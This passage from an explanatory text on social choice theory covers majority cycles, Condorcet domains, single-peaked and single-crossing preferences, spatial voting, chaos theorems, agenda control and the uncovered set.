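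Similarly, whoever prefers a to b also prefers a to c, because the plateau then lies to the left of b, and c is even further from it. If c beats a, then b also beats a, because at least as many voters prefer b to a as prefer c to a, and at most as many prefer a to b as prefer a to c. This rules out a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The mirror image of this argument rules out the opposite cycle.

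The same comparisons show that outright majority victories are transitive, so any finite list of options has at least one that never loses. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) credits Black with showing that single-plateau preferences make the majority relation transitive.

Ties below the top can produce a cycle. Here are nine voters on the same axis:

| Number of voters | Preferences |
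|---|---|
| 4 | a best, b and c tied |
| 3 | b best, then c, then a |
| 2 | c best, a and b tied |

Option a beats b by 4 to 3, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. The two voters who want c don't have single-plateau preferences, since they prefer c to a but are indifferent between a and b. Because they abstain on that pair, a beats b. If the six voters with ties preferred the middle option to the one at the far end, all nine rankings would be single-peaked, and b would beat a by 5 to 4 and c by 7 to 2.

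In practice, a tie on a ballot doesn't always mean that the voter is indifferent, because some voters mark a favourite and leave the rest blank. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* shows that rankings that are "possibly single-peaked", meaning that some way of breaking the ties would make them single-peaked, guarantee neither a transitive majority relation nor a Condorcet winner. So even if a group's true preferences are single-peaked, its ballots can still show a cycle if voters leave out enough comparisons.

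Ties at the top also cause difficulties, even though they don't create cycles. A group could keep the plain median by counting each plateau as a vote for its lower end. This rule is still strategy-proof, but it can miss the Condorcet winner. If two members are equally happy with anything from 10 to 60 and a third wants exactly 60, the median of the lower ends is 10. Yet 60 is a best option for everyone and beats 10 by one vote to none.

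An indifferent voter can also change the result for other people without being worse off. Suppose two members want 10 and 90, and a third is equally happy with anything from 30 to 60. Under the lower-end rule, the third member can make the budget 30 or 60 by reporting that figure. A rule is non-bossy if no voter can change the result without changing how much they like it. Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, prove that for single-plateau preferences only constant rules, which ignore the votes, are non-bossy. For single-peaked preferences, all of Moulin's medians are non-bossy. With plateaus, then, someone could bribe an indifferent voter even under a strategy-proof rule.

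The last two theorems of Moulin's 1984 paper concern plateaus. He extended the generalized Condorcet winner rules to single-plateau preferences and proved that the two versions of IIA still characterise these rules. He then proved that no larger domain is compatible with both versions. The domain is the set of preferences each voter may have, and a larger one contains all the single-plateau preferences on the axis and at least one other.

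Allowing one more ranking is enough to bring back majority cycles. Suppose voters may also rank a best with b and c tied. If two voters do so, two others rank the options c, b, a, and one ranks them b, a, c, then a beats c by 3 to 2, c beats b by 2 to 1, and b beats a by 3 to 2. Moulin's theorem goes beyond this example to cover every rule that might replace pairwise majority and every ranking that might be added.

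Other requirements can give different limits. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, found that the largest sets of preferences on which a rule of this general kind stays strategy-proof depend on how the rule distributes power among the voters. At one extreme, a rule that always chooses 30 is strategy-proof whatever people's preferences are.

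Moulin's limit also applies only to domains that contain every single-plateau preference. It therefore doesn't conflict with Puppe's example, a set of 20 rankings of five options that never produces a cycle when the number of voters is odd.

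## Which other patterns of preference rule out majority cycles?

Puppe's 20 rankings show that a group can avoid majority cycles without a shared axis. If rankings are strict, whether a domain allows cycles depends only on how its rankings order each set of three options.

### The exact condition

There are six ways to rank three options, and they fall into two sets:

| Set | Rankings, best to worst |
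|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z; y, z, x; z, x, y |
| 2 | x, z, y; z, y, x; y, x, z |

If three voters each hold a different ranking from the same set, their majority preferences form a cycle, which is the Condorcet paradox. A domain rules out majority cycles, whatever mix of its rankings the voters hold, exactly when it lacks at least one ranking from each set for every three options. Only the relative order of the three options matters, so a voter who ranks four options x, w, y, z counts as ranking x, y, z.

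Sen's *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966) proved that an equivalent condition, which he called value restriction, is enough to prevent cycles. Ken-Ichi Inada showed in 1969 that the condition is also necessary when the number of voters is odd. Dasgupta and Maskin prove a version for very large populations, where exact ties are negligible, and later use it to compare majority rule with other voting rules.

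One direction is easy to prove. If a domain contains all of set 1 or all of set 2, three voters can each hold a different ranking from that set, and the majority preferences among the three options then form a cycle.

For the other direction, suppose some mix of allowed rankings produces a cycle and no vote is tied. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) shows how to shorten a long cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and other options lead back to a. If c beats a, then a, b and c already form a cycle. If a beats c, we can drop b and still have a cycle. Repeating this leaves three options, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so one voter prefers a to b and b to c, another prefers b to c and c to a, and a third prefers c to a and a to b. Their rankings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c,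 a, b, which make up a full set.

A domain can lack one ranking from each set in nine ways. In every case, the two missing rankings are the only two that put a particular option in a particular place:

| | x, z, y missing | z, y, x missing | y, x, z missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x, y, z missing** | x is never best | y is never in the middle | z is never worst |
| **y, z, x missing** | z is never in the middle | x is never worst | y is never best |
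| **z, x, y missing** | y is never worst | z is never best | x is never in the middle |

Majority rule produces no cycles if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks best, one that nobody ranks worst, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. The option and the rank nobody gives it can differ from one group of three to the next.

Sen's theorem also allows ties, provided that for any three options, an odd number of voters are not indifferent among all three. A tied option counts as holding every place it shares. The earlier nine-voter cycle was possible because of ties below the top. Every option in it takes every place, so the theorem does not apply.

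### Never worst, never best and never in the middle

Single-peaked preferences satisfy the never-worst condition, because no voter ranks the middle one of any three options on the axis last. But the condition doesn't require a shared axis. Suppose everyone ranks D first, but some voters rank the other options A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. Among A, B and C, nobody ranks B worst, and in any three options that include D, nobody ranks D worst. Majority rule therefore can't produce a cycle, even though Ballester and Haeringer showed that this four-option pattern fits no axis.

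Puppe and Slinko (2024), in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*, call such preferences locally single-peaked. A locally single-peaked domain that is as full as it can be has 2^(m−1) rankings of m options, the same number as an ordinary single-peaked domain. But with eight options there are 17,024 types of these full domains, treating domains that differ only in the options' names as the same type, and only one type has a shared axis.

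Single-dipped preferences are a never-best case. If a town must put a waste plant somewhere along a road and everyone wants it as far from home as possible, each resident's favourite site is one end of the road. The end that a majority favours beats every other site. This guarantee no longer holds if some residents have single-peaked preferences, as they might for a dog park. The single-peaked and single-dipped rankings of three sites together include all six possible rankings.

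Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the never-middle case with the 2002 French presidential election, in which the three main candidates were Lionel Jospin, a Socialist, Jacques Chirac, a Conservative, and Jean-Marie Le Pen of the National Front. Polls suggested that nearly everybody ranked Le Pen either first or third. If nobody ranks him second, there is no cycle, because either a majority ranks him first and he wins, or a majority ranks him last and the winner is whichever of Jospin and Chirac beats the other. Such polarisation helps majority rule, though Dasgupta and Maskin leave open whether it is good for France.

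The same condition explains why the 21-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a Condorcet winner even though its rankings are not single-peaked on any axis. Every voter ranks A either first or last, so A is never ranked in the middle of any three options. Among B, C and D, nobody ranks B worst. The profile's four rankings therefore cannot produce a majority cycle, however many voters hold each one.

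With more than three options, never-middle preferences can arise when the options form groups. Suppose there are two left-wing and two right-wing candidates, and every voter prefers both candidates on one side to both on the other. Voters may rank the two candidates within each side either way, which allows eight rankings. The Condorcet winner comes from the side with more supporters, but all voters, including that side's opponents, help decide which of its two candidates wins. Inada showed in 1964 that preferences of this kind, which he called separable into two groups, rule out cycles.

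Some of Moulin's results about lying carry over to these domains. Puppe and Slinko describe a class of strategy-proof rules that exists on every safe domain to which no further ranking can be added. One such rule starts with a default ranking and reverses the order of two options only if every voter ranks them the other way. Suppose nobody may rank a in the middle and the default is a, b, c. If everyone prefers both b and c to a but voters disagree about which of those two is better, the group ranking is b, c, a, so b wins. On a single-peaked domain, this rule is Moulin's median with all n − 1 fixed ballots at the default's favourite.

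### Lining up the voters instead of the options

A profile of preferences is single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line such that, for any two options, the preference between them switches at most once along the line. For example, voters lined up by income have single-crossing preferences over tax rates if, whenever one voter prefers the lower of two rates, every richer voter does too.

With an odd number of voters, the median voter's whole ranking is the majority ranking. To see why, take any two options. Because the preference switches at most once, everyone on at least one side of the median voter must agree with that voter about them. Those voters and the median voter form a majority. For example:

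| Position in line | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, A, C, D |
| 3 | B, D, C, A |
| 4 | D, B, C, A |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |

Voter 3 is in the middle, and the majority ranking is B, D, C, A. B beats D, D beats C, and C beats A, each by three votes to two. With single-peaked preferences, by contrast, only the median voter's first choice is sure to match the group's.

These five rankings aren't single-peaked. A and D are the only last choices, so they would have to be at the ends of the axis. If B were next to A, C would be a valley for voter 3, who prefers both B and D to C. If C were next to A, it would be a valley for voter 1, who prefers both A and B to C.

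Single-peaked preferences are not always single-crossing either. Barberà and Moreno (2008), in *Top Monotonicity*, give an example with three voters whose rankings are z, y, x, w; y, x, w, z; and x, y, z, w. All three are single-peaked on the axis z, y, x, w. But only the first voter prefers z to y, only the second prefers w to z, and only the third prefers x to y. However the voters are ordered, the middle one disagrees with both others about some pair of options, so the preference between those two options switches twice.

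Single-crossing is very restrictive when there are many options. Two voters with different rankings must disagree about at least one pair of options, and the order of each pair can switch only once along the line of voters. A single-crossing profile therefore contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings of m options. For ten options that is 46, while a fixed single-peaked axis allows 512.

### When a winner is enough

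All the conditions so far rule out cycles anywhere in the group's ranking, so there is still a winner if some options drop out. A group that needs only one winner from a fixed list can rely on weaker conditions.

In 1982 the economist Gabrielle Demange replaced the axis with a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two points. A tree with no branches is an ordinary axis. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if the voter prefers a to b whenever a lies on the path from the voter's favourite to b. Elkind and colleagues give the example of choosing a site for a facility on a branching road network when everyone wants it nearby.

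With an odd number of voters, we can find the winner by walking through the tree. We start at any option, and whenever a branch leading away from our current option contains the favourites of more than half the voters, we step into that branch. We never turn back, because the part of the tree behind us holds less than half of the favourites. We therefore stop at some option c where no branch holds a majority. For any other option b, every voter whose favourite lies outside b's branch prefers c to b, because c is either their favourite or on the path from it to b. Those voters are a majority, so c beats b. On an axis, this walk ends at the median peak.

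Preferences that are single-peaked on a tree don't guarantee a full majority ranking. In the earlier profile (x, w, y, z; y, w, z, x; and z, w, x, y), w wins but x, y and z form a cycle. That profile is single-peaked on a tree where w is a junction of three roads and x, y and z are sites at their ends. Trees also can't contain loops, so they don't generally cover options that vary in several respects at once, such as budgets for both schools and roads.

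Barberà and Moreno keep the axis but require less of the voters. Under top monotonicity, if each voter has just one favourite, a voter has to prefer an option y to those further out on the same side only when y is itself somebody's favourite. Black's proof still works because it only ever compares other options with the median peak, which is always somebody's favourite. Here is one of their examples, on the axis x, y, z, w:

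| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z, w |
| 2 | z, w, y, x |
| 3 | w, z, x, y |

Voter 3 prefers x to y although y is closer to w, which single-peakedness rules out. But y is nobody's favourite, so the profile is still top monotonic. The median peak is z, which beats each of the other options by two votes to one. Barberà and Moreno show that this profile is neither single-peaked nor single-crossing.

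They also prove that single-peaked, single-plateau and single-crossing profiles are all top monotonic. Their full definition allows many more ties than single-plateau preferences do. When voters have ties at the top, the winners lie within a range around the median, but the median itself need not win.

Top monotonicity can be useful where people have a private alternative to a public service. A family that plans to pay for private school may prefer no school tax. But the family would use public schools if a high tax made them good, and might prefer that to a moderate tax for schools it would avoid. Its preferences then have two peaks. If nobody's favourite tax lies between zero and some higher rate, top monotonicity never requires a voter to prefer a rate in that gap to one further from their favourite. Barberà and Moreno describe additional conditions under which such preferences are top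 monotonic.

Like single-peakedness on a tree, the condition can leave a cycle below the winner. If three voters rank the options x, y, w, z; w, z, x, y; and w, y, z, x, then w wins because two of them rank it first. But x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. If every option is somebody's only favourite, the condition becomes the same as single-peakedness. It therefore doesn't cover the French election if each of the three candidates has some supporters who rank him first.

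### How large can a safe domain be?

A set of rankings is called a Condorcet domain if majority rule never produces a cycle when every voter's ranking comes from that set. Mathematicians have looked for large domains partly because they let individuals hold more kinds of preference. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, recount that researchers in the 1970s knew several kinds of domain with 2^(m−1) rankings of m alternatives, and one of them conjectured that none could be larger. The conjecture was false, but another author who didn't know about the counterexamples proposed it again in 1992.

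Four options are enough to refute it. A single-peaked axis allows eight rankings, but these nine can never produce a cycle:

- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
- C, A, B, D
- A, C, D, B
- C, A, D, B
- C, D, A, B
- D, C, A, B
- C, D, B, A
- D, C, B, A

They come from a method that Peter Fishburn published in 1997. He put the options in a fixed order and restricted how the middle option of every three can be ranked, alternating between two conditions. Here, when B or C is the middle option, B is never ranked best of the three and C is never ranked worst. For five options, the same method gives the 20 rankings in Puppe's example.

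| Options | Possible rankings | Single-peaked on an axis | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 |

Fishburn's method gives the largest domain for up to seven options. With eight it gives 222 rankings, but a computer search found a domain with 224. According to *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025), this domain has a very different structure from the largest domains for fewer options. The maximum is unknown for nine options or more. Karpov and colleagues used a supercomputer and a method for combining smaller domains to find domains larger than any previously known for every number of options from 9 to 25.

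They also show that, in the long run, the maximum grows by a factor of at least about 2.198 for each extra option, compared with 2 for single-peaked domains. Its growth is at most exponential, according to an upper bound they attribute to Raz. The total number of rankings grows faster than that, so the share that any safe domain can include falls towards zero, whatever condition defines it. Even with eight options, the share is at most 0.6%.

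Which rankings a domain allows matters as well as how many. In Fishburn's nine rankings, nobody may have B as their favourite, which would be a strange assumption about most elections. Puppe and Slinko report a theorem that single-peaked domains are the only Condorcet domains that meet four conditions: the domain cannot be extended, every option can be somebody's favourite, two voters can have exactly opposite rankings, and the domain is connected. A domain is connected if one can get from any allowed ranking to any other by swapping neighbouring options one pair at a time, without leaving the domain. The French example isn't connected, since Le Pen would have to pass through second place to move from first to last, and no allowed ranking has Le Pen second.

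A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible. Puppe and Slinko conjectured that a maximal domain is connected exactly when every three options satisfy a never-best or never-worst condition. *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains* (2025) concerns this equivalence.

A maximal domain can be small. If domains that differ only by renaming the options or reversing every ranking count as the same, there are 18 maximal domains for four options and 688 for five. The smallest for four options has only four rankings: ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA. Adding any fifth ranking would allow a cycle. Maximal domains of four rankings also exist for every larger number of options.

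### Winners without a guarantee

Value restriction guarantees a majority winner for every mix of the allowed rankings. Without it, a group can still have a winner, depending on how many voters hold each ranking.

Elsholtz and List give an exact test for three options when no pairwise vote is tied. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as x, y, z and z, y, x, cancel out in every pairwise vote, so we can remove them. After we remove all such pairs, at most three different rankings remain. There is a cycle exactly when the remaining rankings are (x, y, z), (y, z, x) and (z, x, y), or the reverses of these three, and fewer than half of the remaining voters hold each ranking.

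Suppose 100 voters hold all six rankings:

| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 30 | z, y, x | 10 | 20 |
| y, z, x | 20 | x, z, y | 15 | 5 |
| z, x, y | 15 | y, x, z | 10 | 5 |

The remaining rankings are all of set 1, but 20 of the 30 remaining voters rank the options x, y, z, so there is no cycle and x wins. If six voters switched from x, y, z to z, y, x, 18 voters would remain, and only eight of them would rank the options x, y, z. Then x would still beat y and y would still beat z, but z would beat x by 51 votes to 49.

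This test also shows why it matters little that a few French voters may have ranked Le Pen second. If cancelling the two rankings with Le Pen in second place left a difference of only one percentage point, a cycle would require the other two differences to be within one point of each other. Because of those few voters, a cycle is no longer ruled out for every possible mix of rankings, but they could cause one only in a very close election.

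## What happens when people disagree along more than one dimension?

Many decisions involve several quantities. A council may have to set spending on both schools and roads, and its members may disagree about each. Researchers usually study such decisions with the spatial model, in which each option is a point, and each voter has a favourite or "ideal" point and prefers options nearer to it. Preferences are Euclidean if they depend only on straight-line distance from the ideal point. On a line, Euclidean preferences are single-peaked, so Black's theorem applies, but in a plane even three voters may have no Condorcet winner.

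### Three voters in a plane

Suppose a council is deciding how much to change its spending on schools and roads, in millions. Voter 1's ideal point is (0, 0), or no change to either. Voter 2's is (4, 0), or 4 million more for schools, and voter 3's is (2, 3). The median change is 2 for schools and 0 for roads, so (2, 0) looks like a natural compromise. The table shows how far each voter's ideal point is from (2, 0) and from three other proposals.

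| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 1.08 | 3.52 | 2.52 |
| (3, 2) | 3.61 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| (3, −1.9) | 3.55 | 2.15 | 5.00 |

Voters 1 and 3 are closer to (0.6, 0.9) than to (2, 0), so (0.6, 0.9) wins by two to one. Voters 2 and 3 prefer (3, 2) to (0.6, 0.9). But voters 1 and 2 prefer (2, 0) to (3, 2), which completes a cycle. The voters rank these three proposals as in the Condorcet paradox.

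No proposal that changed only one of the two budgets could have beaten (2, 0). Euclidean preferences are single-peaked along any straight line, with each voter's peak at the point on the line closest to their ideal point, so every line has its own majority winner. The winner is (2, 0) on the horizontal and vertical lines through that point, but it is a different point on the diagonal line from (2, 0) to (0.6, 0.9).

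Every other proposal can lose too. If a proposal is not on the straight line between the ideal points of voters 1 and 3, moving it to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both of them, and together they outvote voter 2. The same is true of the other two pairs. A proposal could avoid defeat only if it lay on all three sides of the triangle, which is impossible.

This agrees with the exact condition for ruling out cycles. If three options do not lie on one line, a voter can rank them in any of the six possible ways, depending on the voter's ideal point. With enough dimensions, the spatial model allows every profile. According to *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024), the number of dimensions needed is at most the smaller of the number of voters and one less than the number of options.

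### The symmetry that a winner requires

In 1967, Charles Plott worked out how voters must be placed for a winner to exist. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) restate his theorem in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. It assumes a finite number of voters with smooth (differentiable) utility functions, at most one of whom has their ideal point at the proposed winner. No small change can then beat that point if and only if the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. If preferences are Euclidean, the point lies on the straight line between the two ideal points in each pair, and large changes can't beat it either.

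For example, five voters with ideal points at (2, 1), (0, 0), (4, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 3) have a Condorcet winner at (2, 1). This point lies on the line between (0, 0) and (4, 2), and on the line between (2, 0) and (2, 3). A rival can be closer than (2, 1) to one voter in each pair but never to both, so it gets at most two of the five votes. The two voters in a pair need not be equally far from the winner.

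This arrangement is fragile. If the voter at (0, 0) moves to (0, 1), that voter is no longer exactly opposite the one at (4, 2). The proposal (1.9, 1.4) then beats (2, 1) by three votes to two, and no other point meets Plott's condition.

Plott's condition is no longer necessary if several voters share an ideal point. Suppose two new members join the original council of three, both with ideal point (2, 1). That point is inside the triangle, so no rival is closer to all three original members. At least one of them therefore votes with the two newcomers, so (2, 1) wins every contest. McKelvey and his co-authors use a similar example to show why the assumption matters.

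Symmetry is still needed in larger populations. McKelvey and colleagues extended the theorem to a continuous spread of voters. If only a negligible share of voters have their ideal point at the winner, the share who want to move from it in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite range. A bell-shaped distribution centred on one point meets this condition, but McKelvey and colleagues expect exact balance to be rare.

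With an even number of voters, an unbeaten point may again be only a weak winner. If four voters have ideal points at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), the centre, (2, 2), never loses, but it ties with (3, 2). The group can still get from (3, 2) to the centre in two votes, because (2.5, 2.5) beats (3, 2) by three to one and then loses to (2, 2) by the same margin. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) prove in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that if preferences are Euclidean and there is only one unbeaten point, which lies inside the set of possible policies, a finite chain of majority votes can always reach it.

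### From almost any point to any other

When no point is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can take a group far from where it started. In the council example, voters 1 and 2 prefer (3, −1.9) to (3, 2). The council can therefore go from (2, 0) to (0.6, 0.9), then to (3, 2), and then (3, −1.9), with a majority approving each step. Yet all three voters prefer (2, 0) to the final proposal.

If we reflect a proposal across the line through two voters' ideal points, its distance from both stays the same. A point just short of the reflection is slightly closer to both, so it beats the original proposal. By repeating this with different pairs of voters, the council could move the proposal as far away as we like.

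Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters have Euclidean preferences and no point is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. McKelvey's 1979 paper, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any two points under much weaker assumptions, requiring only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. In 1978, Norman Schofield gave conditions, for differentiable preferences, under which the group can follow a continuous path where each later point beats the earlier ones. Political scientists often call these results the chaos theorems.

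### How much power does an agenda setter have?

McKelvey saw that an agenda setter, who chooses the proposals and their order, could use such a chain to obtain almost any outcome. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what this would require. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences. At each step, voters must vote for the option they prefer, even if it is only slightly better, without considering what comes next. The setter must also be free to start with the existing policy and to add as many proposals as necessary.

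Ordinary procedure can remove much of this power. Parliaments in the English-speaking world normally put the existing policy to the vote last, so the final outcome must beat it directly. If (2, 0) were the council's existing policy, (3, −1.9) would lose to it three votes to none.

Feld and his co-authors use the yolk to measure how far a group is from having a Condorcet winner. The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line, which is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it, so the yolk is a single point if there is a winner. A larger yolk means the group is further from having one.

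In the council example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle. Its centre is about (2, 1.07) and its radius, r, is about 1.07. With Euclidean preferences, no vote can move the outcome more than 2r further from the centre, so getting from (2, 0) to a point 100 units from the centre would take at least 47 votes. But the setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the existing policy in at most two votes.

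A rule against large changes makes it even harder to move outwards. Feld and colleagues calculate that if r is 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the current policy, one vote can move policy at most 0.58 units further from the centre when it starts 10 units out, and at most 0.2 units when it starts 30 units out. They expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in most groups, and probably to shrink as voters are added. In that case the chaos theorems would still hold, but an agenda setter could make little use of them.

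Some scholars concluded from the theorems that anything can happen in politics. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, reply that having no stable point is a property of a model, and another model of the same events may have one. For instance, if a committee's decisions seem to wander but always match the current chair's ideal point, anyone who knows who is chairing can predict them. The theorems prove that a chain of votes exists, but a group may not follow it. Fiorina and Shepsle note that McKelvey's result did not seem to describe committee experiments where cycles were free to occur.

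### Voting on one dimension at a time

One response is to hold a separate vote on each dimension. In the council example, this produces (2, 0), which no change to schools alone or roads alone can beat. Fiorina and Shepsle attribute this kind of stability to both people's tastes and the institution's rules.

The method can also be strategy-proof. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, define single-peaked preferences for several dimensions. A voter with such preferences likes an option better if it moves closer to their ideal on one dimension without moving further away on any other. Euclidean preferences meet this condition. They prove that if every option can win, any strategy-proof rule on these preferences is a generalised median scheme, the multidimensional counterpart of Moulin's medians. Under the plain median on each dimension, reporting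 honestly gets a voter the closest result they can achieve on every dimension, so lying cannot help.

This argument fails if what a voter wants on one dimension depends on the result on another. Suppose one of three voters would ideally spend 5 on schools and 5 on roads but cares most about keeping the total at 10. The other two both report 8 for schools, and they report 1 and 7 for roads. If the first voter reports honestly, the medians are 8 and 5, for a total of 13. If that voter reports 2 for roads instead, the roads median falls to 2 and the total is exactly 10.

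Even with Euclidean preferences and honest votes, the resulting package can lose a majority vote, as (2, 0) does to (0.6, 0.9). With three dimensions, every voter can prefer another package to the outcome. Suppose each of three voters wants to fund a different one of three projects fully and the other two not at all. Each project loses by two votes to one, so none gets any money. But all three voters would prefer to fund each project at one-third of its full cost, which would reduce each voter's distance from their ideal from 1 to about 0.82.

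The result also depends on which dimensions the group uses. If the council voted on the total change in spending and on the schools change minus the roads change, the voters' ideal totals would be 0, 4 and 5, and their ideal differences would be 0, 4 and −1. The medians are a total of 4 and a difference of 0, which gives (2, 2) instead of (2, 0), even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever defines the dimensions therefore has some power over the outcome. This also applies when people vote issue by issue on how an AI system should behave.

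### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group can also make the existing policy harder to replace by requiring more than a simple majority to change it. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that if voters have continuous and convex preferences over a closed and bounded region with k dimensions, some option is always unbeaten when a challenger needs more than k/(k + 1) of the votes. That threshold is two-thirds for two dimensions and about 91% for ten.

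A lower threshold is enough if voters' opinions are not too scattered. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, show that a 64% rule eliminates all cycles, given restrictions on individual preferences and their distribution. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, weaken these restrictions and prove that the mean voter's favourite option is then unbeatable under the same rule in any number of dimensions.

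The 64% figure can be understood through a simple case in which voters have Euclidean preferences, their ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, and the current policy is the average of those points. A rival policy very close to the average wins nearly every voter on its side of a line through the average. The rival's share is largest when that line is parallel to one side of the triangle, which leaves 5/9 of the voters, or about 56%, on the larger side. For the equivalent shape in k dimensions, the largest share is 1 − (k/(k + 1))ᵏ. This rises with k but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, so a challenger cannot reach 64%.

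The 64% result depends on its assumption about how voters are distributed. The council's three voters are at the corners of a triangle, with nobody in between. Each winner in their cycle gets two votes out of three, or 67%, so a 64% rule doesn't stop the cycle. Greenberg's threshold does, because with three voters it requires unanimity. But then every point in the triangle is unbeaten, and the council keeps whichever one it already has. A 64% rule also lets just over 36% of voters block a change that everyone else wants.

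### Accepting a set of options

The remaining response is to identify a set of reasonable outcomes instead of a single winner. Option A covers option B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and beats or ties everything B ties. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. *The uncovered set in spatial voting games* gives an equivalent description, in which A belongs to the set if, for every other option B, A either beats B or beats some option C that beats B.

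In the council example, (2, 0) covers (3, −1.9). All three voters prefer (2, 0), so any majority that prefers (3, −1.9) to a third option also prefers (2, 0) to that option. The same reasoning excludes every option that is worse for everyone than some other option.

This helps limit agenda power. If the agenda is announced in advance and voters look ahead, the setter cannot obtain an outcome that the existing policy covers. Feld and his co-authors credit this result to Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast.

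If there is a strict Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered option. But if the council's list contained only the three proposals in the cycle, all three would be uncovered, because each beats one of the others, which in turn beats the third. With every point in the plane available, the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre. For this council, the circle of that radius contains the whole triangle, so the limit doesn't rule out any compromise between the voters.

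Experiments suggest that the uncovered set predicts group choices well. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) reports majority-rule experiments with groups of five on computers and groups of 35 on paper. Outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when the participants' preferences changed. This is stronger evidence when the set is small, because a large set can include most of the options that no alternative would improve on for everyone.

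A group that can adopt several options at once can look for a Condorcet winning set. For every option outside such a set, a majority of voters must each prefer some member of the set to that option, though different voters may prefer different members. In the council example, (0, 0) and (4, 0) form such a set. They are the ideal points of voters 1 and 2, so those two voters form the required majority against any other proposal. If the council must adopt a single budget, however, it still has to choose between the two.

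## How often do real groups have a majority winner?

In almost every large election for which researchers have voters' rankings, one candidate or party beats each of the others in a two-way vote. Small groups choosing among many options lack such a winner more often. But real preferences are almost never exactly single-peaked, so something weaker than a shared axis must usually be preventing cycles.

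### If every ranking were equally likely

The usual theoretical baseline, known as impartial culture, assumes that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three options, three voters can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. A cycle arises only if the voters hold the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox or their reverses. They can divide each set among themselves in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or about 5.6%, have no Condorcet winner.

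With more voters, the chance of having no winner rises towards about 8.8%. We can derive this limit from option x's two contests. Voters who rank x first support it in both, voters who rank it last oppose it in both, and voters who rank it second support it in one and oppose it in the other. On average, two-thirds of voters therefore move x's two margins in the same direction and one-third move them in opposite directions, so the margins have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

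In a large electorate these margins are approximately normally distributed. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is about 30.4% when ρ is 1/3. Each of the three options has this chance of winning both its contests. Only one can do so, so the chance that a winner exists is three times as large, about 91.2%. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for any number of options.

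More options make a winner less likely. In simulations with 25 voters, there is no winner about 8% of the time with three options, 24% with five and 48% with ten. For a fixed number of voters, the chance of a winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, credits Robert May and Lisa Sauermann with working out how fast. With 2k − 1 voters and n options, the chance shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k). When there are already many options, having four times as many roughly halves the chance for three voters, and having eight times as many cuts it to about a quarter for five voters.

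### Why the baseline exaggerates cycles

The impartial culture assumption makes large elections implausibly close. With a million voters, the typical margin in a two-way vote is about a thousand votes, or 0.1% of the electorate, so chance decides every contest however many people vote.

A small amount of shared opinion changes this. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 voters rank the options x, y, z, and the other 95% choose rankings at random. On average, x then leads y, y leads z, and x leads z by 500 votes each, while random variation typically moves each margin by about 100. A cycle would occur only if at least one of these leads reversed, and the chance of that producing a cycle is less than one in a million.

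Majority winners are also more common in models where voters prefer nearby options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and a spatial distribution of preferences common in political science. With three options, a majority winner existed 98% of the time, compared with about 92% under impartial culture. With 50 options, the share fell to 59%.

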